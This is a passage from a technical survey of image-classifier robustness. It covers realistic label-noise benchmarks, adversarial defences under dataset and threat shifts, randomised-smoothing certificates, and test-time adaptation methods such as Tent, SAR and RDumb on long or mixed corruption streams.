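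They also propose more realistic artificial noise. A network trained on correct labels estimates which wrong classes each image resembles, and the software picks a wrong label according to those estimates. But the software draws each image's risk of a wrong label at random, so the image's content affects only which wrong label it might get. With two classes, only one wrong label is possible, so dark cats would be labeled "dog" no more often than bright ones.

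*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) corrupts images and then has a varied pool of voters label them, so wrong labels result from poor image quality. On CIFAR-10, this can produce label distributions closer to human uncertainty than those of an existing artificial benchmark. With these labels, Co-teaching and DivideMix failed in ways they didn't when unreliable raters produced similar amounts of noise. Both methods had done well on the human labels in CIFAR-N, so success on one set of human errors doesn't guarantee success when poor images cause the errors.

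Other recent benchmarks combine several sources of noise. *FNBench* (2025) covers federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. It includes artificial noise, the human labels from CIFAR-N, and the labels from Clothing1M, which were taken from text on shopping websites and cover a million pictures.

Artificial noise remains popular partly because researchers know exactly which labels they have changed. *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing* (2026) tests how well methods rank aerial images by how inaccurate their building outlines are. It uses artificial errors because scoring such a ranking requires the correct outlines, which real noisy datasets usually lack. It leaves to future work whether its findings apply to real mapping errors.

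## Adversarial defences when the inputs shift

Developers usually test defences against adversarial perturbations on images from the same source as the training images, as does RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of defended classifiers. RobustBench has a separate ranking for accuracy on corrupted images, but neither ranking covers attacks on foggy or noisy images, which a classifier that reads road signs could face.

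### Dataset shifts and threat shifts

In research on attacks, "robustness" usually means robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly even after an attack. Let D be the distribution of the images and T(x) the set of altered versions of image x that the threat model allows. Robust accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{Rob}(f; D, T) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x') = y \;\text{ for every } x' \in T(x)\big)$$

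Researchers cannot test every x′, so they search for a damaging change and count an image as robust if they find none. A weak search misses some damaging changes and so overstates the defence's robustness.

A dataset shift changes only D. For example, the pictures are now foggy, but an attacker may still change each colour value by at most 8/255. A threat shift changes only T. For example, the attacker warps the familiar pictures or alters their colours. Both shifts can occur together in deployment.

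### OODRobustBench

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models under each of the two kinds of shift separately. Of these, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ₂ perturbations of length 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. The other 15 were trained to withstand other attacks or ordinary corruptions.

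The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts, consisting of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, four natural shifts for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet). Its threat shifts are six attacks that most of the models were not trained against. Two use an ℓp norm, but with a larger bound or a different p. ReColor changes colours, StAdv warps the image, and PPGD and LPA limit the change by a learned measure of how different two images look.

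The table shows the average loss of robust accuracy in percentage points.

| Setting | Dataset shifts | Threat shifts | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 20 | 42 | 31 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 | 24 |

Part of the 42-point loss occurs because some of the new attacks are stronger, not just unfamiliar. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ₂ length 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the length the ℓ₂ models were trained to resist.

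Dataset shifts can lower accuracy under attack both by causing errors of their own and by making the remaining correct answers easier to overturn. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ setting scored 93.2% on ordinary images without an attack and 70.7% with one, so the attack overturned 24% of its correct answers. Under the dataset shifts, it scored 76.0% without an attack and 44.4% with one, so the attack overturned 42%.

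In the same setting, the average loss varied widely by type of shift. It was 38 points on small versions of ImageNet-R's drawings and other renditions, 32 under low contrast and 30 in fog, but only 8 to 12 under the three kinds of noise.

The best and worst models in Li, Wang and colleagues' main table lose similar shares of their robust accuracy over both kinds of shift. The best falls from 70.7% to 40.1% and the worst from 43.3% to 25.0%, so they keep about 57% and 58% respectively. The paper concludes that progress on the ordinary test brings diminishing returns under shift, because the best model loses 30 points and the worst only 18, but the best loses more points mainly because it starts from a higher accuracy.

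HAT, a variant of adversarial training, failed most severely. It lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and dropped from 22nd place on ordinary images to 57th under the shifts. The drop in rank is a poor measure of the problem because noise makes up only 5% of the overall score. Noise accounts for three of the 15 corruptions, corruptions for half of the dataset-shift score, and dataset shifts for half of the overall score. HAT's excess loss on the three noise types averages about 33 points, which lowers its overall score by 1.6. It fell 35 places because many models have nearly the same score. Noise should have much more weight when evaluating a model for a camera that works in the dark.

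The failure may not be inherent to HAT, since only one of its four published versions collapsed. Models trained with AutoAugment, which made an ordinary network accurate in both fog and noise, showed a similar collapse that was milder but more consistent. The cause is unknown.

Robustness to corruptions gave almost no protection against attacks. CARD-Deck, which then led RobustBench's ranking for corrupted images, scored 83.5% under the dataset shifts, higher than any of the leading adversarially trained models. Under adversarial attack, it scored 1.0% on ordinary images and 0.5% on shifted ones.

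### How well the ordinary test predicts robustness under a shift

Across models, clean accuracy on shifted data often rises linearly with clean accuracy on ordinary data, and robust accuracy showed the same pattern. For most dataset shifts, a linear fit between the models' robust accuracies on ordinary and shifted data had an R² above 0.9. The trend in clean accuracy doesn't by itself imply the trend in robust accuracy, because training for robustness usually lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy on ordinary images did not predict robust accuracy on shifted ones.

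The fit partly depends on including weak models. When Li, Wang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring models, R² fell considerably for noise, fog, contrast and a few other shifts. The line would therefore be less useful for choosing among the ten best defences than the R² for the whole collection suggests.

The lines also predict a ceiling. If a future model had perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images and the trend continued, its robust accuracy under dataset shifts would be the slope times 100 plus the intercept, which is 66% for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, 71% for CIFAR-10 with ℓ₂ attacks and 43% for ImageNet. For fog on ImageNet the slope is about 0.1, so a gain of ten points on the ordinary test predicts a gain of about one point in fog.

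The ImageNet ceiling is a long extrapolation. The best ImageNet model had a robust accuracy of 59.8% on ordinary images, 40 points short of perfect. The ceiling also depends on the scale on which one draws the line. From the published scores of individual models, the fitted line works out at

$$\mathrm{Rob}_{\text{shifted}} \approx 0.486\,\mathrm{Rob}_{\text{ordinary}} - 5.8$$

with both in percent. On the logit scale, a line through the same predictions at 32.0% and 57.8% is almost indistinguishable between those points, but any rising line on that scale reaches 100% when ordinary robustness does.

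| Robust accuracy on ordinary images | Straight line | Logit line |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | 15% |
| 57.8% | 22% | 22% |
| 80% | 33% | 43% |
| 90% | 38% | 61% |

We can't tell from the existing models which extrapolation is right. Based on them, though, a defence that improves by a few points on the ordinary ImageNet test should gain about half as many under the average dataset shift.

Robustness was much harder to predict under some threat shifts. Robustness to one ℓp attack predicted robustness to another fairly well, with an R² above 0.7 in every setting, and it also predicted robustness to ReColor. But for models trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, it had almost no relationship with robustness to LPA or to the warping attack StAdv. Two models scored 53.8% and 53.5% on the ordinary test but averaged 46.2% and 27.9% against the six new attacks. The first used a training method called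 hypersphere embedding, which rose from 70th place to third when the ranking included the shifts.

Developers may be able to predict a model's robustness in a new setting from unlabelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer on attacked images. Agreement on shifted images followed agreement on unshifted ones, with an R² of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 for impulse noise. This suggests that an existing method for estimating accuracy from agreement would also work for robust accuracy. However, CIFAR-10.1 is a re-collected test set and so only a mild natural shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) used 29 shifted datasets to test ten algorithms that predict clean accuracy from unlabelled images. Most did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

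### Training on several domains

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) concluded, more optimistically, that robustness generalises to new domains. They trained networks on several domains and tested them on one they had held out. The PACS dataset, for instance, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, so a network might be trained on the first three and tested on sketches. For a more practical test, they used Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from different hospitals.

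The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked versions of the images. The next table gives their accuracy with and without an ℓ∞ attack of up to 2/255. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, the share of correct answers that remained correct under attack.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, training domains → new domain | Robust accuracy, training domains → new domain | Correct answers that survived |
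|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 82% → 75% |
| OfficeHome | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 73% → 65% |
| VLCS | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 74% → 68% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 74% → 14% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 87% → 67% |

On the first three datasets, most of the loss comes from lower clean accuracy, and the defence transfers well. On TerraIncognita, a set of camera-trap pictures from different places, the defence almost disappears. On Camelyon17, clean accuracy fell by 4 points while robust accuracy fell by 22, so a hospital that checked only clean accuracy would be misled.

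The two studies found similar losses but drew different conclusions. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 24 points over these five datasets, within the 18 to 27 points that Li, Wang and colleagues found under dataset shifts. That study emphasised the loss relative to robustness on ordinary images. Alhamoud and colleagues also compared their networks with undefended ones, whose robust accuracy in the new domains was below 1%, and emphasised how much robustness remained.

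The studies also differ in design. The models in OODRobustBench were mostly trained on a single source of images, and they faced perturbations two to four times as large as those in Alhamoud and colleagues' study. Training on several domains could teach a network to rely on features that all the domains share, and those features may also be harder to attack. But Alhamoud and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include networks trained on one domain, so it can't show whether variety in the training data helped.

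TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, raised robust accuracy in both the training domains and the new one on all five datasets, but in most cases it lowered clean accuracy. On PACS, the undefended network scored 80.2% on clean images from the new domain, compared with 75.3% after ordinary adversarial training and 72.3% after TRADES. A developer who expects unfamiliar images but no attackers would do better without either defence.

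### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because a better search may find perturbations that the test missed. Randomised smoothing does offer one, for changes up to a certain length. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input image x and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run f on every copy and count its answers.
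3. Return the most frequent answer.
4. From the counts, work out a value p that the true probability of this answer almost certainly exceeds.
5. If p is above one half, certify that g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ₂ distance R of x.

The radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where p_A is the probability of the most frequent answer and p_B that of the runner-up. In practice one sets p_A = p and assumes the worst for the runner-up, p_B = 1 − p, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

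To see where this comes from, suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ. The noisy copies now spread around x + δ instead of x. The attacker gains most if the images on which f gives the original answer all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the worst case in the same way, as a half-space. In that case the probability of the original answer drops from p to

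$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other f leaves the attacker worse off, so the guarantee holds for every classifier. With σ = 0.25, it looks like this:

| Probability p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

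The certificate has a small chance of being wrong because p is estimated from a sample. Alhamoud and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. Even if f gave the same answer on all 100,000 copies, R could not exceed about 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports an ImageNet classifier that was both correct and certified to a radius of 127/255, or about 0.5, on 49% of test images. An attacker who spread a change of that size evenly across an image's 150,528 values could alter each value by only a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The noise added for smoothing is much larger than this radius, with a typical length of about 194 when σ = 0.5.

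The method works only if f can recognise very noisy images. Developers either train f with added noise or put a denoiser in front of it, often a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by removing noise in steps. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), a diffusion model misjudges the noise, so f receives images unlike those it was trained on. The defence therefore creates a distribution shift even when the camera and scene are unchanged. Training f to withstand this shift significantly raised certified accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

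### Certificates on corrupted images

The proof holds wherever x came from, so a certificate computed for a foggy picture is as valid as one for a sharp picture. But a certificate for the sharp picture doesn't extend to the foggy one. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image modestly, by adding 0.1 to every value, moves it a distance of 5.5, almost ten times the radius of 0.58. The system has to compute a new certificate for each image it receives.

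A shift can make the new certificate less useful in two ways. First, fog may make f less consistent. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.70, the radius shrinks from 0.58 to 0.13. Second, f may be consistently wrong. If it labels 99% of the noisy copies of a foggy truck "ship", the system certifies "ship" to a radius of 0.58. The guarantee is true, since no small perturbation will change the answer, but the answer is wrong, and in deployment there is no label to check it against.

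Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured the combined effect with the average certified radius (ACR), which counts a wrong answer as a radius of zero:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = y_i]$$

They sorted the 15 standard corruptions into three groups by frequency. These are the results for networks trained with Gaussian noise:

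| Test images | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | ImageNet, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| Noise, pixelation, JPEG (high frequency) | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Blurs, elastic distortion (middle) | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Brightness, contrast, fog, frost, snow (low) | 0.301 | 0.155 |
| All 15 corruptions | 0.363 | 0.256 |

On ImageNet, the average radius falls by 57% across all corruptions and by 74% across low-frequency ones. Smoothing relies on training with noise and has the same weakness to low-frequency changes such as fog.

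The average certified radius (ACR) doesn't show how much of a drop comes from wrong answers. If 100 images all have a radius of 0.5 and fog makes 40 of the answers wrong, the ACR drops to 0.3. It also drops to 0.3 if every answer stays right but each radius shrinks to 0.3. The first case is worse for a user, who couldn't tell the 40 certified mistakes from the correct answers.

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose FourierMix, which randomly alters the strength and position of the waves that make up each training image, at all frequencies. They combine it with a penalty for giving different predictions on altered copies of the same image. Together they raised the ACR on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.363 to 0.460, a gain of 27%. Most of the gain came from the penalty, since a simpler penalty of the same kind, with Gaussian noise alone, reached 0.439. On ImageNet with the standard corruptions,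 the full method barely improved on the simpler one (0.397 against 0.395). It helped slightly more on ImageNet-C̄, the set of ten dissimilar corruptions (0.411 against 0.395).

The ranking of training methods again depended on which corruptions were tested. Adding AutoAugment to noise training raised the average certified radius (ACR) slightly on the standard CIFAR-10 corruptions, from 0.363 to 0.372, but lowered it on the set of dissimilar corruptions, from 0.314 to 0.304. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between AutoAugment's operations and the standard corruptions.

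Alhamoud and colleagues found a much smaller loss on PACS, where the average radius of a ResNet-50 fell by only about 6% in the new domain. The loss in the new hospital was four times as large. They describe their figure as an average over correctly classified images, so it may leave out the harm from wrong answers that Sun and colleagues include. Visual similarity did not predict the result. Photographs were the domain least like the other three by a standard statistical measure, yet for some kinds of change the average radius was higher on them than in the training domains.

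### Certifying accuracy for a whole distribution

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a bound on how many mistakes to expect from a classifier after a shift, which a certificate for one image can't provide. They measure a shift by its Wasserstein distance ε, the smallest average change per image that turns the original distribution into the shifted one. The attacker or the weather may change some images a lot and others not at all, as long as the average stays within ε.

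Their classifier applies one random change to each image before labelling it. If two images are close, their randomly changed versions overlap heavily, so the classifier often receives the same input from both and must perform similarly on them. For Gaussian randomness with standard deviation σ, the accuracies before and after the shift satisfy

$$|\mathrm{acc}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{after}}| \;\leq\; \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

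where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. The random change need not be pixel noise. For colour shifts, the method multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2 to the power of three random numbers, and ε is the average size of the shift in those exponents.

A hypothetical classifier is 85% accurate with this randomisation at σ = 0.8. If the new camera shifts the exponents by an average of 0.2, which makes red about 15% stronger if only red changes, its accuracy can fall by at most about 10 points, to 75%. If the average shift is 0.8, the bound is 38 points and the guaranteed accuracy is 47%.

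On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed accuracy under small shifts of colour, hue, brightness and saturation was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network. These guarantees cover natural changes that are far too large for a pixel-based certificate, but only if the chosen transformation accounts for the whole shift. If no colour adjustment turns the old picture into the new one, the distance between them is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. A new camera changes blur, noise and framing as well as colour, so a guarantee for colour shifts alone can't certify accuracy on its images. The developer also has to know how large ε will be in use, and the shift must leave the labels unchanged.

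### Model size and training data

More training data made defended models better under shift, mostly by making them better in general. Li, Wang and colleagues compared versions of one large CIFAR-10 network that had learned with and without extra images:

| Extra training images | Robust accuracy, ordinary images | Under dataset shifts | Under threat shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 35.9% | 29.4% |
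| Generated by a network | 66.2% | 42.8% | 33.7% |
| Real | 66.0% | 42.6% | 34.0% |

Training on extra data raised robust accuracy under dataset shifts by almost 7 points. Adversarial effective robustness, the amount by which a model exceeds the linear trend between robust accuracy on ordinary and shifted inputs, rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 points. Real images had no clear advantage over generated ones as extra data. Larger models gained less on new attacks (threat shifts) than on familiar ones. Going from a ResNet-50 to a ResNet-152 on ImageNet raised robust accuracy by 11.6 points on ordinary images, 4.9 under dataset shifts and 3.5 under threat shifts.

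*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after they are altered. On average, this rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. At 3.2 points per tenfold increase, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would cut the success rate from about 36% to 23%. Even this probably overstates the effect of data, because models with more training data also tended to be larger.

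Their "attacks" include ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, random colour changes and geometric patterns overlaid on the image. None uses the model's weights to search for the most damaging small change, so the results mostly concern corruptions and natural shifts. These results can't show that a large modern model would resist an ℓp attack on ordinary or shifted images.

Data quality also seemed to matter. DINOv2, trained on a curated collection, had the lowest success rate at 10.3%, slightly below models trained on about 155 times as many images. Many CLIP models did worse than their training set sizes would suggest, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to poorly filtered web data. These comparisons are between finished models that also differ in other ways.

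One of their experiments amounts to a small test of threat shift. They fine-tuned ResNet-50s on images with geometric patterns in certain colours. The networks became robust to patterns of other shapes, but not to patterns in new colours.

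## Adapting a classifier to its inputs during use

Most classifiers keep the weights they had at the end of training, even if their inputs change later. Test-time adaptation methods instead adjust the network during use, based on the unlabelled images it is classifying. Many of these methods change only the batch-normalisation layers, which most convolutional networks contain.

### Updating the normalisation statistics

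A network computes many features from an image, such as how strongly it responds to stripes. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts each feature's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies by a scale γ and adds an offset β:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

In ordinary use, μ and σ keep their values from the training set. If fog raises a feature in every image, μ is out of date, and later layers receive numbers unlike those in training. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore combine the training mean μ_s with the mean μ_t of the current batch of n images:

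$$\mu = \frac{N\mu_s + n\mu_t}{N+n}$$

N is the weight given to training, as though μ_s came from N images. The variance gets the same treatment.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 in training and a mean of 2 across 64 foggy images. With N = 16, the new mean is (16 × 0 + 64 × 2)/80 = 1.6. Subtracting it lowers the foggy images' mean to 0.4, which removes 80% of the shift.

Now suppose the air is clear, the feature responds to stripes with a mean of 2 on zebras, and all 64 images show zebras. The same update removes 80% of what separated zebras from other animals. The layer can't distinguish the two cases, because the batch mean is 2 in both. If the batch had the same mix of classes as the training set, the other animals would bring the mean back to about 0, and any remaining difference would come from the fog.

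On ImageNet-C, the update lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 62.2% without retraining, slightly better than the 63.4% of a network trained with adversarial noise. The error was 65.0% with batches of eight images, and 71.4% with a single image when N was 16. Schneider and colleagues argue that scores without adaptation underestimate the robustness available in many applications, since dirt on a factory camera or a sandstorm around a car affects many images in a row.

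### Entropy minimisation

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go further and also train γ and β during use. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of images and compute μ and σ from it alone, ignoring the training values.
2. Run the network to get a probability for each class, and give the most probable class as the answer.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c, and average it over the batch. Entropy is low when the network is confident.
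4. Change γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy. All other weights, more than 99% of the total, stay fixed.
5. Use the new γ and β on the next batch.

A prediction of 70%, 20% and 10% for three classes has an entropy of 0.80, while one of 90%, 5% and 5% has an entropy of 0.39. Reducing the entropy in this way helps if the favoured class is right but reinforces the mistake if it is wrong. Wang and colleagues justify Tent by showing that more confident predictions on corrupted images are more often correct. Tent's error rate on ImageNet-C was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for updating the normalisation statistics alone.

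Tent failed to adapt a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. The network misclassified 71.3% of the photographs before adaptation and 79.8% afterwards, probably because most of the answers Tent reinforced were wrong.

Low entropy doesn't require correct predictions. A network that labels every image a zebra with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the best possible value of Tent's objective.

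### What the usual protocol assumes

Wang and colleagues shuffled the images and presented them in batches of 64 on ImageNet. Schneider and colleagues gave each batch a single corruption at a single severity. Researchers also usually reset the network to its original weights before each new corruption in such tests. These conditions favour adaptation because large batches give accurate means, shuffling keeps one class from dominating a batch, and resetting the weights leaves little time for mistakes to accumulate.

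Using one corruption at a time matters because a mean can only correct a change that the images share. If fog raises a feature by 2 in half of the batch and dusk lowers it by 2 in the other half, the batch mean is still 0 and the new mean corrects neither. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, almost the whole gain disappeared. They also tried the update on images that nobody had corrupted:

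| Test images | ResNet-50, no adaptation | Updated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 39.2% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet-C, shuffled | 38.9% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| ObjectNet (unusual viewpoints and backgrounds) | 21.8% | 24.0% |

Accuracy did not improve on ImageNetV2, the re-collected test set, and the error rate on ImageNet-A stayed above 99%. These results fit the explanation, since renditions differ from photographs in some consistent ways, but each ObjectNet picture is unusual in a different way, and new mean values can't correct for a chair being upside down. The gain of 11.5 points on simulated corruptions is therefore a poor predictor of the gain on natural shifts, even with large shuffled batches.

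### Small batches, mixed corruptions and ordered classes

A phone app may receive one picture at a time, a server may pool pictures from users in different weather, and a camera trap may photograph the same herd for an hour. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) simulated these situations with ImageNet-C at its highest severity. They compared batch normalisation with group and layer normalisation, which compute statistics for each image separately and so don't depend on the rest of the batch. Their own method is called SAR.

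| Network and method | No adaptation | Images in class order | One image at a time | 15 corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm, Tent | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, group norm, Tent | 30.6% | 22.0% | 21.5% | 13.4% |
| ResNet-50, group norm, SAR | 30.6% | 37.2% | 34.5% | 38.3% |
| Vision transformer, layer norm, Tent | 29.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 16.5% |
| Vision transformer, layer norm, SAR | 29.9% | 58.0% | 56.3% | 57.1% |

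With batch normalisation, Tent ruined the classifier's accuracy in all three settings. An accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The effect also depends on severity, since the same combination's accuracy rose slightly, from 39.7% to 41.1%, on mixed corruptions of medium strength.

Changing the type of normalisation removes the problem of misleading batch means but not the problem with entropy. Under strong Gaussian noise, the group-norm network began to give every image the same label. As this happened, the gradients, which determine how far each update moves the weights, grew suddenly and then dropped almost to zero.

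SAR has three parts intended to prevent this. It skips images whose predictions have high entropy, because these tend to produce large and unreliable updates. It looks for values of γ and β at which entropy stays low under small changes, so that one bad update does less damage. It also restores the original values if average entropy becomes very low, because this can mean that the network is giving every image the same label. On the transformer with classes in order, adding these parts one by one raised accuracy from 47.6% to 53.1%, then 54.5%, then 58.2%. Nearly all of the last gain came from snow and frost, where the network would otherwise have failed.

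SAR still fails on some corruptions, which average accuracy doesn't show. When test images arrived sorted by class, SAR lowered the group-norm ResNet's accuracy from 40.4% to 23.9% in snow and from 18.7% to 7.1% under elastic distortion.

Another remedy is to adapt to each image separately and then restore the weights. MEMO does this using altered copies of each image, and the order and mix of images in the stream don't affect it. It raised the batch-norm ResNet's accuracy from 18.0% to about 24% in all three settings. But in a speed test on the group-norm network, MEMO took 55,980 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 110 for Tent and 115 for SAR.

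### Long streams

A deployed camera may run for months. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tests adaptation over longer periods with a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), which has 7.5 million images per run. Each image has two corruptions, one of which gradually fades as the other grows stronger. The software sets their severities so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would score about 34%, 17% or 2% throughout, depending on the difficulty level. Harder images alone therefore can't explain a fall in accuracy.

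The earlier long test joined the 15 strongest ImageNet-C corruptions into one stream a tenth as long. The table compares the two.

| Method, on ResNet-50 | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Updated statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
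| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA is a version of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive images, and EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original weights. CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. On the shorter stream, ETA and CoTTA looked like clear improvements, but on the longer one CoTTA did worse than the unadapted network at all three difficulty levels, and ETA did worse at two of them. Updating only the statistics never did worse than the unadapted network, because that method recomputes them for each batch and so errors don't accumulate.

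RDumb selects and weights images as ETA does but restores the network's original weights every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. On the medium stream, these resets raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%. EATA was nearly as accurate on the ResNet-50. On a vision transformer, however, EATA scored 38.5%, below the unadapted network's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%.

Resets also have drawbacks. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and argues that no single interval is likely to suit every stream. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes choosing both when to reset and which parts of the network to restore.

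Such settings are hard to choose for adaptation methods in general. According to *BoTTA* (2025), a benchmark for adaptation on small devices, the ten methods tested in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) were sensitive to their settings, dependent on the model they started from and limited in robustness. Press and colleagues chose their interval using labelled images with four held-out corruptions. A developer can do the same, but can't check the choice against the images that arrive in use, because they have no labels. The classifier's confidence can't replace labels when the adaptation method itself raises that confidence.

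Schneider and colleagues found that the effect of updating the statistics depended on the starting model. The update lowered the mean corruption error of a large network trained on ImageNet from 66.6% to 56.7%. For the same design pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the error barely changed (51.7% to 51.6%), and for a still larger version it rose from 45.7% to 47.3%.

### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

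Recent results still depend heavily on which stream of inputs is used. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. They shuffled the classes and used a fresh network for each combination. Tent gained 13.3 points on average, but 28 on noise and only 5 on weather. Each method made the network worse in six or seven of the 75 cases, mostly mild changes of brightness, fog or contrast where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate.

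Adaptation is harmful in few of the benchmark's cases, but a camera that works mostly in good conditions could encounter such cases every day. In the resizing experiments described earlier, adaptation also increased the losses from small software differences.

Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran the methods through 256 consecutive batches without a reset and saw no collapse. Their result doesn't contradict the failures that Press and colleagues found, because 256 batches is about a quarter of RDumb's reset interval, and a full CCC run has about 117,000 batches.

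Some researchers now combine several difficulties, as in *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026), which uses a setting where the corruption drifts and a few classes dominate each batch. To keep the dominant classes from distorting the update, a method can store earlier images in a memory and adapt to a varied selection of them. *ADVMEM* (2025) tests this on streams made from object-tracking data and reports that a well-initialised memory helps considerably, particularly when the classes are very unbalanced.

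But a remedy for unbalanced classes may fail on a long stream of inputs. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* reports that RoTTA, which uses such a memory, scored 29.7% on joined ImageNet-C with unbalanced classes, against 18.0% without adaptation. On the easy version of CCC, it scored 2.3%, against 33.9% without adaptation.

The same tests show that researchers use the word "unbalanced" loosely. ETA scored 43.6% on joined ImageNet-C whether or not the classes were unbalanced, but its close relative EATA fell to 0.9% when Niu and colleagues presented the classes strictly in order. The two streams probably cluster each class to different degrees, so a claim of robustness to unbalanced classes is hard to interpret without a description of the stream.

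The usual tests also leave out speed. *Tempora* (2026) evaluates nine methods under time limits, but otherwise keeps the favourable protocol, with shuffled batches, one corruption at a time and a reset between corruptions.

There is less evidence from natural shifts. On ImageNet-D109, which contains pictures in several styles, such as paintings and sketches, the classifier scored 32.5% without adaptation. With ETA, it scored 41.2% on the first pass through the data and 34.2% on the twentieth, so most of the benefit had worn off, but ETA was still better than no adaptation. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses photographs from individual camera traps, where the order of the classes reflects how groups of animals and their predators move.

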